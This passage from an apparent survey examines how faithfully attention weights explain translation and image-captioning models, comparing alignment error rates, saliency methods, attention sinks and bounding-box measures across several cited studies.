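A model translating "Herzlichen Dank, Herr Burtone" could begin with "Thank", which corresponds to "Dank", or with "Mr", which corresponds to "Herr". The attention weights are the same whichever word it chooses, so the most heavily weighted source word can't be the right one for both. The weights may accurately describe what went into the whole set of probabilities, but they can't explain why the model gave "Thank" a higher probability than "Mr".

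The standard test makes this problem worse. Hand-drawn links exist only for human translations, so researchers force the model to reproduce a human translation and record its weights as it does so. If the model was about to write a different word, the weights may suit that word. When Ding and colleagues let the models write their own translations from German to English, attention's error rate fell from 38.5 to 27.4 percent for a convolutional network and from 53.4 to 50.2 percent for a transformer. Removing this mismatch is probably not the only reason for the drop, because the models' own translations were also more literal, and automatic alignment programs produced their reference links.

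Reading the weights one step later avoids the problem. The decoder receives each word it chooses as input for the next step, so the next set of weights can depend on that word. *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2021) reports that this method lowered a transformer's alignment error rate from 47.7 to 29.8 percent.

But the later weights can't have influenced a word that the model had already written. They show which source word resembles that word, and they help to produce the next one. Ferrando and Costa-jussà therefore used the earlier weights to study the model's predictions, even though these have a higher alignment error rate.

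### Words that depend on the translation so far

A decoder also uses the target prefix, the part of the translation it has already generated. After "ladies and", an English speaker would expect "gentlemen" without seeing any source sentence. Alignment still links "gentlemen" to a source word, and attention over the source can't show the influence of "ladies" because that word is in the prefix.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained a six-layer transformer on 1.9 million German–English sentence pairs and tested it on 508 pairs that people had aligned by hand. They added a little random noise to the vectors of the source words, then separately to those of the prefix (the words already translated), and measured how much the probability of the next word varied each time. In a speech thanking a Mr Burtone for his report, "gentlemen" depended heavily on the prefix, and gradients indicated that "ladies"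 was the word that mattered. Similarly, "by" depended on "begin", and "for" on "thanking".

When predicting words like these, the model put much of its attention weight on the end-of-sentence token or the final full stop of the source. The end-of-sentence token was an attention sink because its value vector had almost zero length. In one of five training runs, the model used the full stop as the sink instead.

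The decoder adds the attended input to its own representation of the prefix. When the sink takes most of the attention weight, the source adds little and the sum comes mostly from the prefix. The model can thus use the sink to control how much the source contributes to each word.

In the layer with the best alignments, 60.6 percent of attention's alignment errors were links to the two final tokens. These errors involved ordinary function and content words, words without a direct translation, and the endings of words that the model had split into pieces, such as "Burtone" ("bur", "t" and "one").

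Ferrando and Costa-jussà still call attention informative, because a high weight on a final token indicates that the model is relying mainly on the prefix. This defence is reasonable, but readers need to know which tokens have value vectors near zero. Otherwise, they could conclude from the attention map that a full stop produced "gentlemen". The weights also don't show which word of the prefix mattered, so the researchers needed gradients to find "ladies".

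Their direct evidence on the two kinds of context comes mainly from that one sentence. For the whole test set, they counted how often each type of word gave a final token more than half of its attention weight:

| Type of word | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Prepositions and similar words | 49.1 |
| Particles | 33.9 |
| Nouns | 24.0 |
| Adjectives | 13.1 |
| Determiners | 9.4 |
| Auxiliary verbs | 4.5 |

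Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that attention is more likely to go to a final token when the model is predicting a function word. But determiners and auxiliary verbs are also function words, and their shares are far below that of nouns. The figures better fit their other explanation, that the weight goes to a final token when the preceding words largely determine the next one. A preposition often follows from the verb before it, as "for" does from "thanking".

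Ignoring the final tokens and taking the highest weight among the remaining source words lowered the error rate from 47.7 to 39.3 percent, so the correct word sometimes had the highest remaining weight even when the final tokens had most of the attention. Most of the errors remained, and some were unavoidable because a word without a direct translation may have no correct source word.

### Changing the weights for one word at a time

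Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, applied Jain and Wallace's reasoning to translation. They trained a recurrent German–English model and replaced its attention weights for each output word separately, so that a change at one word could not affect the next. The replacement weights either gave a different source position the highest weight or weighted all positions equally.

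In one sentence, the model produced "accessible" while attending mostly to "verfügbar", the German word for it. It still produced "accessible" when the researchers removed all weight from "verfügbar" and put most of it on "alle" ("everyone").

The table shows how often the model kept its original word. Function words, such as "the" and "of", have little meaning of their own.

| Change to the weights | Function words kept (%) | Content words kept (%) |
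|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 33 | 6 |
| Uniform | 53 | 11 |
| Highest weight removed | 52 | 15 |
| At least one of the changes above | 68 | 21 |
| All weight on the top position | 71 | 83 |
| Highest weight kept, the rest made uniform | 86 | 86 |

Function words made up about two thirds of the output, so roughly half of all output words stayed the same under at least one of the first three changes to the attention weights. The share that would stay the same under some change must be at least as high, because Moradi and colleagues tried only these three alternatives to the original weights. They conclude that attention weights can't reliably explain a translation model's decisions.

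The paper's own figures support a more favourable conclusion for content words. Removing the most heavily weighted position changed 85 percent of these words, and keeping only that position preserved 83 percent, so the model usually did depend on the hidden state with the highest weight.

Function words depended less on where the attention weight was, as expected from Ferrando and Costa-jussà's account of the prefix. The end-of-sentence token was among the most stable, staying the same 94 percent of the time. Moradi and colleagues therefore warn against using attention to explain why a translation stopped too early. Some content words were also stable, including "bit" (88 percent), "course" (87 percent) and "states" (73 percent). These words often complete fixed phrases such as "a little bit", "of course" and "United States", so the prefix may have been enough to predict them.

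A hidden state in a recurrent encoder can carry information about words other than the one at its position. In the source sentence, "alle" comes directly before "verfügbar", so its hidden state may well have contained the meaning of "verfügbar". If so, the two attention maps for "accessible" don't contradict each other, because both put weight on states that contain that meaning. Moradi and colleagues changed only the weights, so their test can't rule this out.

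### Ways to get better alignments

Ding and colleagues replaced attention with saliency, a score based on gradients. For a source word with input vector x and a translated word t, it is

saliency = (gradient of p(t) with respect to x) · x

where p(t) is the probability that the model gives to t. The score depends on t, so "Thank" and "Mr" can have different source words even though the attention weights are the same for both. It also traces the influence back through the encoder to the source word itself, which attention weights on hidden states can't do.

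On a transformer translating from German to English, the plain version of this score had an error rate of 77.7 percent, compared with 53.4 percent for attention. Ding and colleagues attribute the high error rate to gradients that change sharply from one point to the next. Averaging the score over 30 copies of the input, each with random noise added, lowered the error rate to 36.4 percent. Averaging the attention weights in the same way raised their error rate slightly, to 55.8 percent, so the noise alone doesn't explain the improvement.

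The table compares methods on the same 508 German–English sentence pairs. "Corrected" means that Ferrando and Costa-jussà ignored the final tokens and gave more weight to attention heads that had more influence on the output. GIZA++ is another alignment program from the era of statistical machine translation.

| Method | Alignment error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Transformer attention, last layer | 53.4 |
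| Transformer attention, best layer | 47.7 |
| Attention multiplied by vector length | 41.4 |
| Attention, corrected | 38.5 |
| Averaged saliency, transformer | 36.4 |
| Attention read one step later | 29.8 |
| fast-align | 28.4 |
| Averaged saliency, convolutional network | 27.3 |
| Added alignment layer | 26.6 |
| Attention read one step later, corrected | 22.1 |
| GIZA++ | 21.0 |

The transformer's saliency score may be slightly better than it should be, because Ding and colleagues chose the amount of noise using 30 of the test sentences. The row on vector length uses Kobayashi and colleagues' method, which gives little weight to sinks because their vectors are short.

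The architecture also makes a large difference. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, the error rate of raw attention was 38.5 percent for the convolutional network, 42.8 percent for the recurrent network and 53.4 percent for the transformer. The transformer's weights were slightly more concentrated than those of the other two, but more often in the wrong place.

In a 2019 study, Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero added an alignment layer to the translation network and trained it to link the source sentence to its translation. The layer's weights reflect how it predicts words, which may differ from how the decoder predicts them.

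Garg and colleagues (2019) instead supervised the model's own attention, training one of the transformer's heads to reproduce alignments from GIZA++. GIZA++ has an error rate of 21.0 percent by this measure, so the head learns from some incorrect alignments. The head's alignments can also improve whether or not the rest of the model relies on them. Ding and colleagues also cite a 2017 finding by Ghader and Monz that training attention on alignments sometimes made a model lose important information. Ferrando and Costa-jussà consider methods less interesting for interpreting a model if they add trained parts or outside alignments.

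None of these error rates covers the prefix. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) describes ALTI+, a 2022 method that traces the contributions of the source and the prefix through all the layers of a transformer. Other researchers have used ALTI+ to detect hallucinations, in which a model writes fluent text that has little to do with the source. A high contribution from the prefix is a warning sign of hallucination, and an alignment score would not measure it.

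### Ranking explanations by how well they teach

Nourbakhsh and colleagues compared eight explanation methods by a different criterion. They applied each method to a trained translation model, the teacher, to make maps that score every source word for every word of the translation. An untrained student model then learned to translate from 220,000 sentence pairs with the maps built into its attention, and it also received maps for the test sentences. They ranked the methods by how much the maps improved the student's BLEU score.

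One of the eight methods, value zeroing, sets the value vector of one token to zero, leaves the queries and keys unchanged, and measures how much the representation changes. It should therefore give a low score to a sink, whose value vector is already close to zero.

The table shows German–English BLEU scores for six of the methods. In these runs, the researchers multiplied the student's attention scores by the maps, which generally worked best. Marian-MT and mBART are the two teachers, and mBART is about eight times as large. In the middle column, the student had to reproduce the teacher's translations instead of human ones.

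| Maps given to the student | Marian-MT, human translations | Marian-MT, its own translations | mBART, human translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 54.6 | 26.1 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 75.4 | 39.0 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 74.2 | 51.4 |
| Gradient × activation, last encoder layer | 37.7 | 70.0 | 32.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 67.3 | 28.8 |
| Saliency | 33.8 | 66.6 | 28.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 29.1 | 59.7 | 24.9 |

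Attention and value zeroing also performed best for French and Arabic. Random maps lowered the German–English score to 23.0, so the gains required informative maps.

The ranking measures how much information a map gives the student about a particular translation. The researchers computed each map from a finished translation, then gave it to a student that had to produce that same translation. They acknowledge this and use the BLEU scores only to compare the methods. But a map can reveal a translation without showing what the teacher relied on. For example, a map that encoded the English words in an arbitrary pattern of scores could rank very high, much like the attention weights that encode a label in Bai and colleagues' experiments.

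Nourbakhsh and colleagues present the middle column as a test of faithfulness, and it comes closer to one because it uses the teacher's own output. But the student still receives a map of the answer, and the researchers never changed a source word to see whether the teacher's translation changed as the map implied.

The maps improved translation when the researchers added them to the student's encoder, where attention normally links source words to one another. In the encoder–decoder attention, which links the two languages, most maps made the student's translations worse. Replacing the student's weights there with the teacher's attention lowered BLEU from 25.8 to 15.7. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the maps mislead the student when its own translation departs from the one the map describes. If the maps were useful mainly as explanations of which source word produces which target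 word, they should have helped most in the encoder–decoder attention.

The design may also have favored attention. The researchers averaged attention over all layers but took most of the gradient scores from the first layer, so the table compares layers as well as methods. They also found that the most useful maps were those whose three highest-scoring source words another transformer could predict best. A transformer's own attention is likely to do well on that criterion, whether or not it is faithful.

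The results for mBART agree with the earlier evidence on sinks, since the model's attention gave the last source token a high weight for every translated word. When the researchers added the maps to the student's scores instead of multiplying, attention lowered BLEU slightly, from 26.1 to 25.0, while value zeroing raised it to 43.4. Both methods describe the same attention layers, but value zeroing also accounts for the vectors that the weights multiply. Neither kind of map includes the target prefix, so this ranking gives a method no credit for showing that "gentlemen" came from "ladies".

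## Image captioning

Captioning models produce an attention map for each word they write, and researchers can compare that map with a hand-drawn box around the object the word names. In these comparisons, attention favours the right object, but often by less than published example maps suggest. The comparisons leave out the many words in a caption that don't name an object.

### What the attention map leaves out

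Before generating each word, Xu and colleagues' model uses its LSTM decoder's previous hidden state to weight 196 patch vectors. But information about the image can also reach a word without passing through that word's weights. The model sets the decoder's starting state from the average of all 196 vectors, so the decoder has a rough summary of the whole photograph before it attends to any patch. The decoder's memory also keeps information from the patches it attended to for earlier words. Each vector also describes an area that overlaps heavily with those of its neighbours, so a bright spot on the attention map doesn't mark the exact pixels that the vector describes.

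The soft attention version multiplies the attended input by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes for each word. As with gated heads in language models, the attention map doesn't show this number.

The training loss also includes a penalty that spreads attention over the photograph:

penalty = λ × [(1 − s₁)² + … + (1 − s₁₉₆)²]

Here sᵢ is the total weight that patch i receives over the whole caption. In a caption of C words, these totals add up to C, so the part in brackets equals 196 − 2C + (s₁² + … + s₁₉₆²). It is smallest when every patch has the same total.

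One of the model's captions was "A dog is standing on a hardwood floor", which has eight words and therefore eight units of attention weight. If the dog filled a tenth of the photograph, even coverage would give it only 0.8 units. The word "dog" alone would exceed that if all its weight fell on the dog. Xu and colleagues found that the penalty improved BLEU and made the captions richer. But it also shifts the weight for words such as "is" and "on" towards patches that received little weight from the nouns, whether or not those words depend on them.

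### Words with and without a place in the image

"Dog" and "frisbee" name things that an annotator can outline, and an adjective such as "red" usually belongs to the same region as its noun. A number word such as "three" may depend on several separate regions. "Kitchen" describes the whole scene, while "of" and "the" don't correspond to any part of it. Dependence is therefore sparse for many nouns in a caption, but not for every word.

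In *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2016) evaluated attention only for noun phrases, because they considered the correct map for other words ambiguous or meaningless. To build target maps for training, they automatically matched words to labelled objects by word-vector similarity. This linked "kitchen" to spoons and ovens, so they gave scene words equal weight over the whole image instead. The method also had trouble with words that have a clear location, matching both "girl" and "woman" to every person in the photograph.

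### Attention compared with object boxes

Pandey and colleagues trained the model of Xu and colleagues on COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs with boxes around 80 kinds of object. The model received only the photographs and captions during training. The researchers listed words for each kind of object by hand, and whenever the model wrote one of these words, they compared its attention map with the object's box.

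They enlarged the map to 224 by 224 pixels and represented the box as a grid of the same size, with 1 inside the box and 0 outside. They then computed the cosine between the attention weights α and the box v:

cosine = (α · v) / (length of α × length of v)

The cosine is 1 if the weights are equal inside the box and zero outside. The averages on the validation images were:

| Attention map | Average cosine with the box |
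|---|---|
| All weights from the model | 0.54 |
| The model's top 20 patches set to 1, the rest to 0 | 0.43 |
| 20 random patches set to 1, the rest to 0 | 0.24 |

Pandey and colleagues conclude that attention aligns significantly with the object's location. The last two rows support this, because both maps select exactly 20 patches and differ only in how they choose them. The score of 0.54 isn't comparable with the random score, because a map that gives some weight to every patch has an advantage on this measure.

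A map with equal weights everywhere shows how large this advantage is. If the box covers a fraction p of the image, the map's cosine score is √p. When the box covers a quarter of the image, the score is therefore 0.5, even though the map contains no information about the object. The paper doesn't report this baseline.

Its appendix illustrates the problem with an image divided into four parts, one of which the object fills. A "bad" attention model gives the parts weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and its cosine is about 0.59, higher than the trained model's average on COCO. Choosing one part at random gives an average of only 0.25.

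The random score on COCO allows a rough estimate of the missing baseline, the score for uniform attention. If each weight fills a square block of pixels, 20 random patches have an expected cosine of √(20/196) × √p, or 0.32√p, where √p is the score for uniform attention. The random average of 0.24 then implies that uniform attention would have scored about 0.75. If the enlargement blends neighbouring weights linearly, the estimate falls to about 0.53, and stronger smoothing would lower it further. The trained model's 0.54 may therefore be no better than uniform attention, even though its highest-weighted patches clearly contain information about location.

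The word lists add some noise. For example, "catcher" counts as a word for a baseball glove, although it names the player, and "animal" appears in the lists for cats, dogs, horses and several other categories. A map can therefore match the word the model wrote and still score low because the measurement uses the wrong box.

### Attention correctness

Liu and colleagues measured attention correctness, the total attention weight inside the region that a word describes. This measure has a simpler baseline because, with uniform attention, it equals the share of the image that the region covers.

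They tested the model of Xu and colleagues on Flickr30k, using boxes that annotators had matched to the noun phrases in its captions. In one test, they forced the model to reproduce human captions, which gave 14,566 noun phrases. In the other, the model wrote its own captions, and they kept only noun phrases that also appeared in a human caption of the same image. This left about 900 phrases. They also trained a supervised version with the loss

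loss = caption loss + λ × attention loss

where the attention loss is lower when more of the weight is in the marked box. Words without a box add nothing to it. The table shows the percentage of attention weight inside the correct box. The last three rows divide the phrases in the model's own captions by box size.

| Captions and boxes | Uniform | Ordinary training | Supervised attention |
|---|---|---|---|
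| Human captions | 32.1 | 38.4 | 43.3 |
| Model's own captions | about 40 | 52.0 | 57.9 |
| Small boxes | 12.0 | 24.8 | 36.8 |
| Medium boxes | 37.3 | 53.7 | 61.2 |
| Large boxes | 73.6 | 81.2 | 82.6 |

On human captions, ordinary attention put only 6 percentage points more weight on the correct region than uniform attention did, and more than 60 percent of its weight fell outside that region. Small boxes are the most informative because an attention map can't score well on them by accident. Ordinary attention doubled the uniform score on these boxes, and supervised attention tripled it. The average small box covers an area equal to about 23 of the 196 patches, so the coarse grid doesn't explain why so much weight still missed these objects.

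Even the 6-point advantage may be slightly too large. A phrase's score is the highest score of any of its words, which favors attention maps that change from word to word. If the maps for the words in "a red ball" put 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 of their weight on the ball, the phrase scores 0.3. Uniform attention has the same map for every word, so taking the highest score doesn't raise its result. Liu and colleagues report that using the average instead did not change their main conclusion.

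The advantage over uniform attention was 12 points when the model wrote its own captions, twice as large as when researchers forced it to write given ones. One likely reason is that the weights may suit a different word from the one the model is forced to write, a mismatch that also affects tests of translation models. The two tests also used different phrases. Those from the model's own captions had larger boxes and included only phrases that a person had also used.

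Supervision slightly improved the captions' BLEU-4 scores, which measure overlap with reference captions in sequences of up to four words. The score rose from 20.1 to 21.0 on Flickr30k and from 26.9 to 27.6 on COCO, where the target maps came from automatically matching words to objects.

Liu and colleagues also divided the Flickr30k test images into three equal groups by attention correctness. BLEU-4 was 28.1 in the highest group, 26.1 in the middle group and 25.4 in the lowest. They present this as evidence that better attention goes with better captions. But correctness is automatically higher when the object is large, and photographs with one large object may be easier to describe. Grouping the images by how much their correctness exceeded that of uniform attention would have reduced this problem.

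### Soft, hard and hybrid attention on COCO

Vashisht and Ramaswamy tested their hybrid method, which starts with soft attention and then switches to hard attention, on the same kind of captioning model. They adapted SAIF for captions by finding the step at which the model gave an object's word its highest probability, then adding up the attention weight inside the object's box at that step. They lowered the threshold for a high value from 0.8 to 0.3 because captioning has many patches and a large vocabulary. They gave all methods equal computing time.

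| Method | SAIF (%) | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | 23.2 | 20.9 |
| Hard | 11.1 | 10.4 |
| Hybrid | 24.2 | 20.4 |

The hybrid scored one point higher than soft attention on SAIF and half a point lower on BLEU-4. Without error bars, a difference this small doesn't establish an improvement. The hybrid's advantage was much larger on the CIFAR-10 mosaics. The paper gives no result for marginal likelihood on COCO, so it is unknown whether that loss function would have helped more.

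The lower threshold also makes the results harder to interpret. Uniform attention exceeds 0.3 whenever a box covers more than 30 percent of the image. In Liu and colleagues' Flickr30k tests, the average box covered 32 to 40 percent. COCO boxes may be smaller, but some of the objects that count towards SAIF could still have passed the attention half of the test without selective attention. The other half requires the model to give the object's word a high probability, which uniform attention doesn't guarantee.

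Hard attention probably did poorly because the model was not fully trained. Xu and colleagues reported a BLEU-4 of 25.0 for hard attention on COCO, slightly above the 24.3 for soft attention. During training, their hard model also used soft attention's weighted average instead of a single patch for half of the images, chosen at random. Without that help, hard attention's slow start is harder to overcome in limited computing time. The SAIF of 11.1 therefore reflects the quality of this model's captions more than where a well-trained hard model would attend.

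### Words that follow from earlier words

After "talking on a cell", a captioning model can predict "phone" from the preceding words alone. Ordinary attention weights must still sum to one over the image patches, so the model produces an attention map for "phone" whether or not it uses the image.

Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Knowing When to Look*, gave their captioning model an alternative to the image. Their visual sentinel is a vector that the model computes from the decoder's memory. It competes for attention with the 49 patches of a 7 by 7 grid, and the decoder receives

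attended input = βs + (1 − β)c

Here s is the sentinel, β is its attention weight, and c is the weighted average of the patches. Lu and colleagues call 1 − β a word's visual grounding probability. For each word, they averaged this probability over all the captions containing it.

| Kind of word | Examples | Weight on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, attributes and numbers | "cat", "dishes", "yellow", "three" | High |
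| More abstract words | "crossing", "during" | Intermediate |
| Function words | "the", "of", "to" | Low |
| Objects that the previous word implies | "phone" after "cell" | Relatively low |

The model learned these differences without any information about grammar. In individual captions, words such as "red", "woman" and "snowboard" had probabilities above 0.9. A word's probability could also vary with its place in the caption. "A" usually had a high probability at the start, where the model had to determine whether there was one object or several, but a much lower one in "on a table".

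Grounding probabilities also depend on the training data. For words that appear in both COCO and Flickr30k, the rank correlation between the two sets of probabilities was only 0.48. "Sheep" had a high value on COCO but not on Flickr30k, and "hair" had a high value on Flickr30k but not on COCO. The probabilities therefore describe how a particular model uses words, and can't serve as a general list of visual words.

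Without the sentinel, the attention for "of" spread around the borders and corners of the image. This resembles an attention sink, where a model puts surplus weight. But Lu and colleagues did not measure the length of the border patches' vectors or the patches' effect on the output, so the weight may have had some influence on the output. They regard this attention as a source of noise, since errors on "of" would train the attention layer to respond to irrelevant patches.

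The sentinel improved the captions. CIDEr, which measures agreement with several human captions and gives more credit for distinctive words, rose from 1.029 to 1.085 on COCO and from 0.493 to 0.531 on Flickr30k. Localization improved much less. For each object word, Lu and colleagues drew a box around the largest highlighted region and divided its overlap with the correct box by the total area the two boxes covered. The average rose from 0.362 to 0.373. They conclude that learning when to attend also helps a model learn where to attend, but the gain is small and the models with and without the sentinel wrote different captions.

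A word can depend on the image even when its visual grounding probability is low. At every step, the decoder also receives a vector that summarises the whole photograph, and the sentinel comes from a memory that already contains this information. "Phone" could therefore depend on the image even if β were 1. A researcher could test this by keeping the words "talking on a cell" fixed, replacing the photograph and checking whether the probability of "phone" changes.

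### Attention that lags behind the caption

*Prophet Attention* (2022) describes a related problem that it calls deviated focus. The model computes its attention from the words it has already generated, so it can keep attending to an object from earlier in the caption. In one example, the model attends to an umbrella while generating "wearing", which describes the woman. The word is correct, so checking the caption would not reveal the misplaced attention.

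Because the whole caption is available during training, the remedy computes a second set of attention weights from later words and trains the ordinary weights to match them. A map computed using "wearing" can favour the woman, whereas one computed from "holding an umbrella" may still favour the umbrella. Translation researchers found a similar advantage when they read attention weights one step later, after the model had received its output word as input.

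*Prophet Attention* reports better captions and better agreement between attention and object locations on Flickr30k Entities and COCO. The model generates its own target attention maps, unlike in the supervised attention of Liu and colleagues, so the better agreement doesn't come from training directly on the bounding boxes.

When the model writes a new caption, however, the later words don't exist yet, so ordinary attention has to be computed without them. Lu and colleagues reduced the delay another way, by computing attention from the decoder's current hidden state instead of the previous one. That state includes the latest word written but not the word the model is about to choose, so the model still uses the same attention map to score every possible next word.

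### Objects that appear together

Photographs also contain objects that predict one another, like the dogs and grass in the earlier example. If most surfboards in the training data appear near the sea, a captioning model can use the waves to predict "surfboard". It may do so even when its attention map highlights the surfboard, because the decoder's starting state contains a summary of the whole scene.

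Xu and colleagues include "A person is standing on a beach with a surfboard" among their examples of wrong captions. A model could make such a mistake because it has learned to associate beaches with surfboards, or because an object in the image looks like a surfboard. A reader can use the attention map to help choose which patches to examine, but not to determine which explanation is correct.

An attention map can also highlight the right object when the caption misidentifies it. For one photograph, the hard attention model of Xu and colleagues described a woman holding a donut, while their soft attention model described her holding a clock. Lu and colleagues found that their model attended to reasonable regions even when its captions were wrong, and apparently failed because it couldn't count the objects or recognise their texture. Attention to the right object is therefore weak evidence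 that the model has identified it correctly.

The comparisons with boxes all test the label standard. To test reliance, researchers would need to change the photograph. They could replace the surfboard with more sea, keep the earlier words of the caption fixed and measure the change in the probability of "surfboard". They could then do the same with an equally large area of waves. If replacing the waves had a larger effect, an attention map that highlighted the surfboard would be plausible but unfaithful.

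### Applying these measures to vision-language models

The box measurements above come from recurrent decoders with one attention map per word. Many vision-language models instead convert an image into tokens and pass them to a transformer with the text. Each new word then has many maps, and averaging them can hide a few heads that locate objects well. The weights also sum to one over image and text together, so researchers must decide whether to rescale the image's share before comparing it with a box.

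Attention sinks also complicate the comparison, since they can form on image patches that contain little information. Suppose a head puts 0.7 of its weight on text, 0.2 on a sink in the sky and 0.1 on a dog. When the image weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the dog has 0.33. If its bounding box covers a quarter of the photograph, that is only slightly more than the 0.25 it would get from uniform attention. But if the sink's value vector is close to zero, nearly all of the image's contribution to the head's output comes from the dog.

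Moving attention from text to image tokens may not stop a model from inventing objects. The extra weight might go to an attention sink and add nothing, or to tokens showing a beach, which make "surfboard" more likely even if the image contains none. A test of such a method should therefore count invented objects directly. It should also check how many real objects the captions still mention, because a model can avoid mistakes by writing less.
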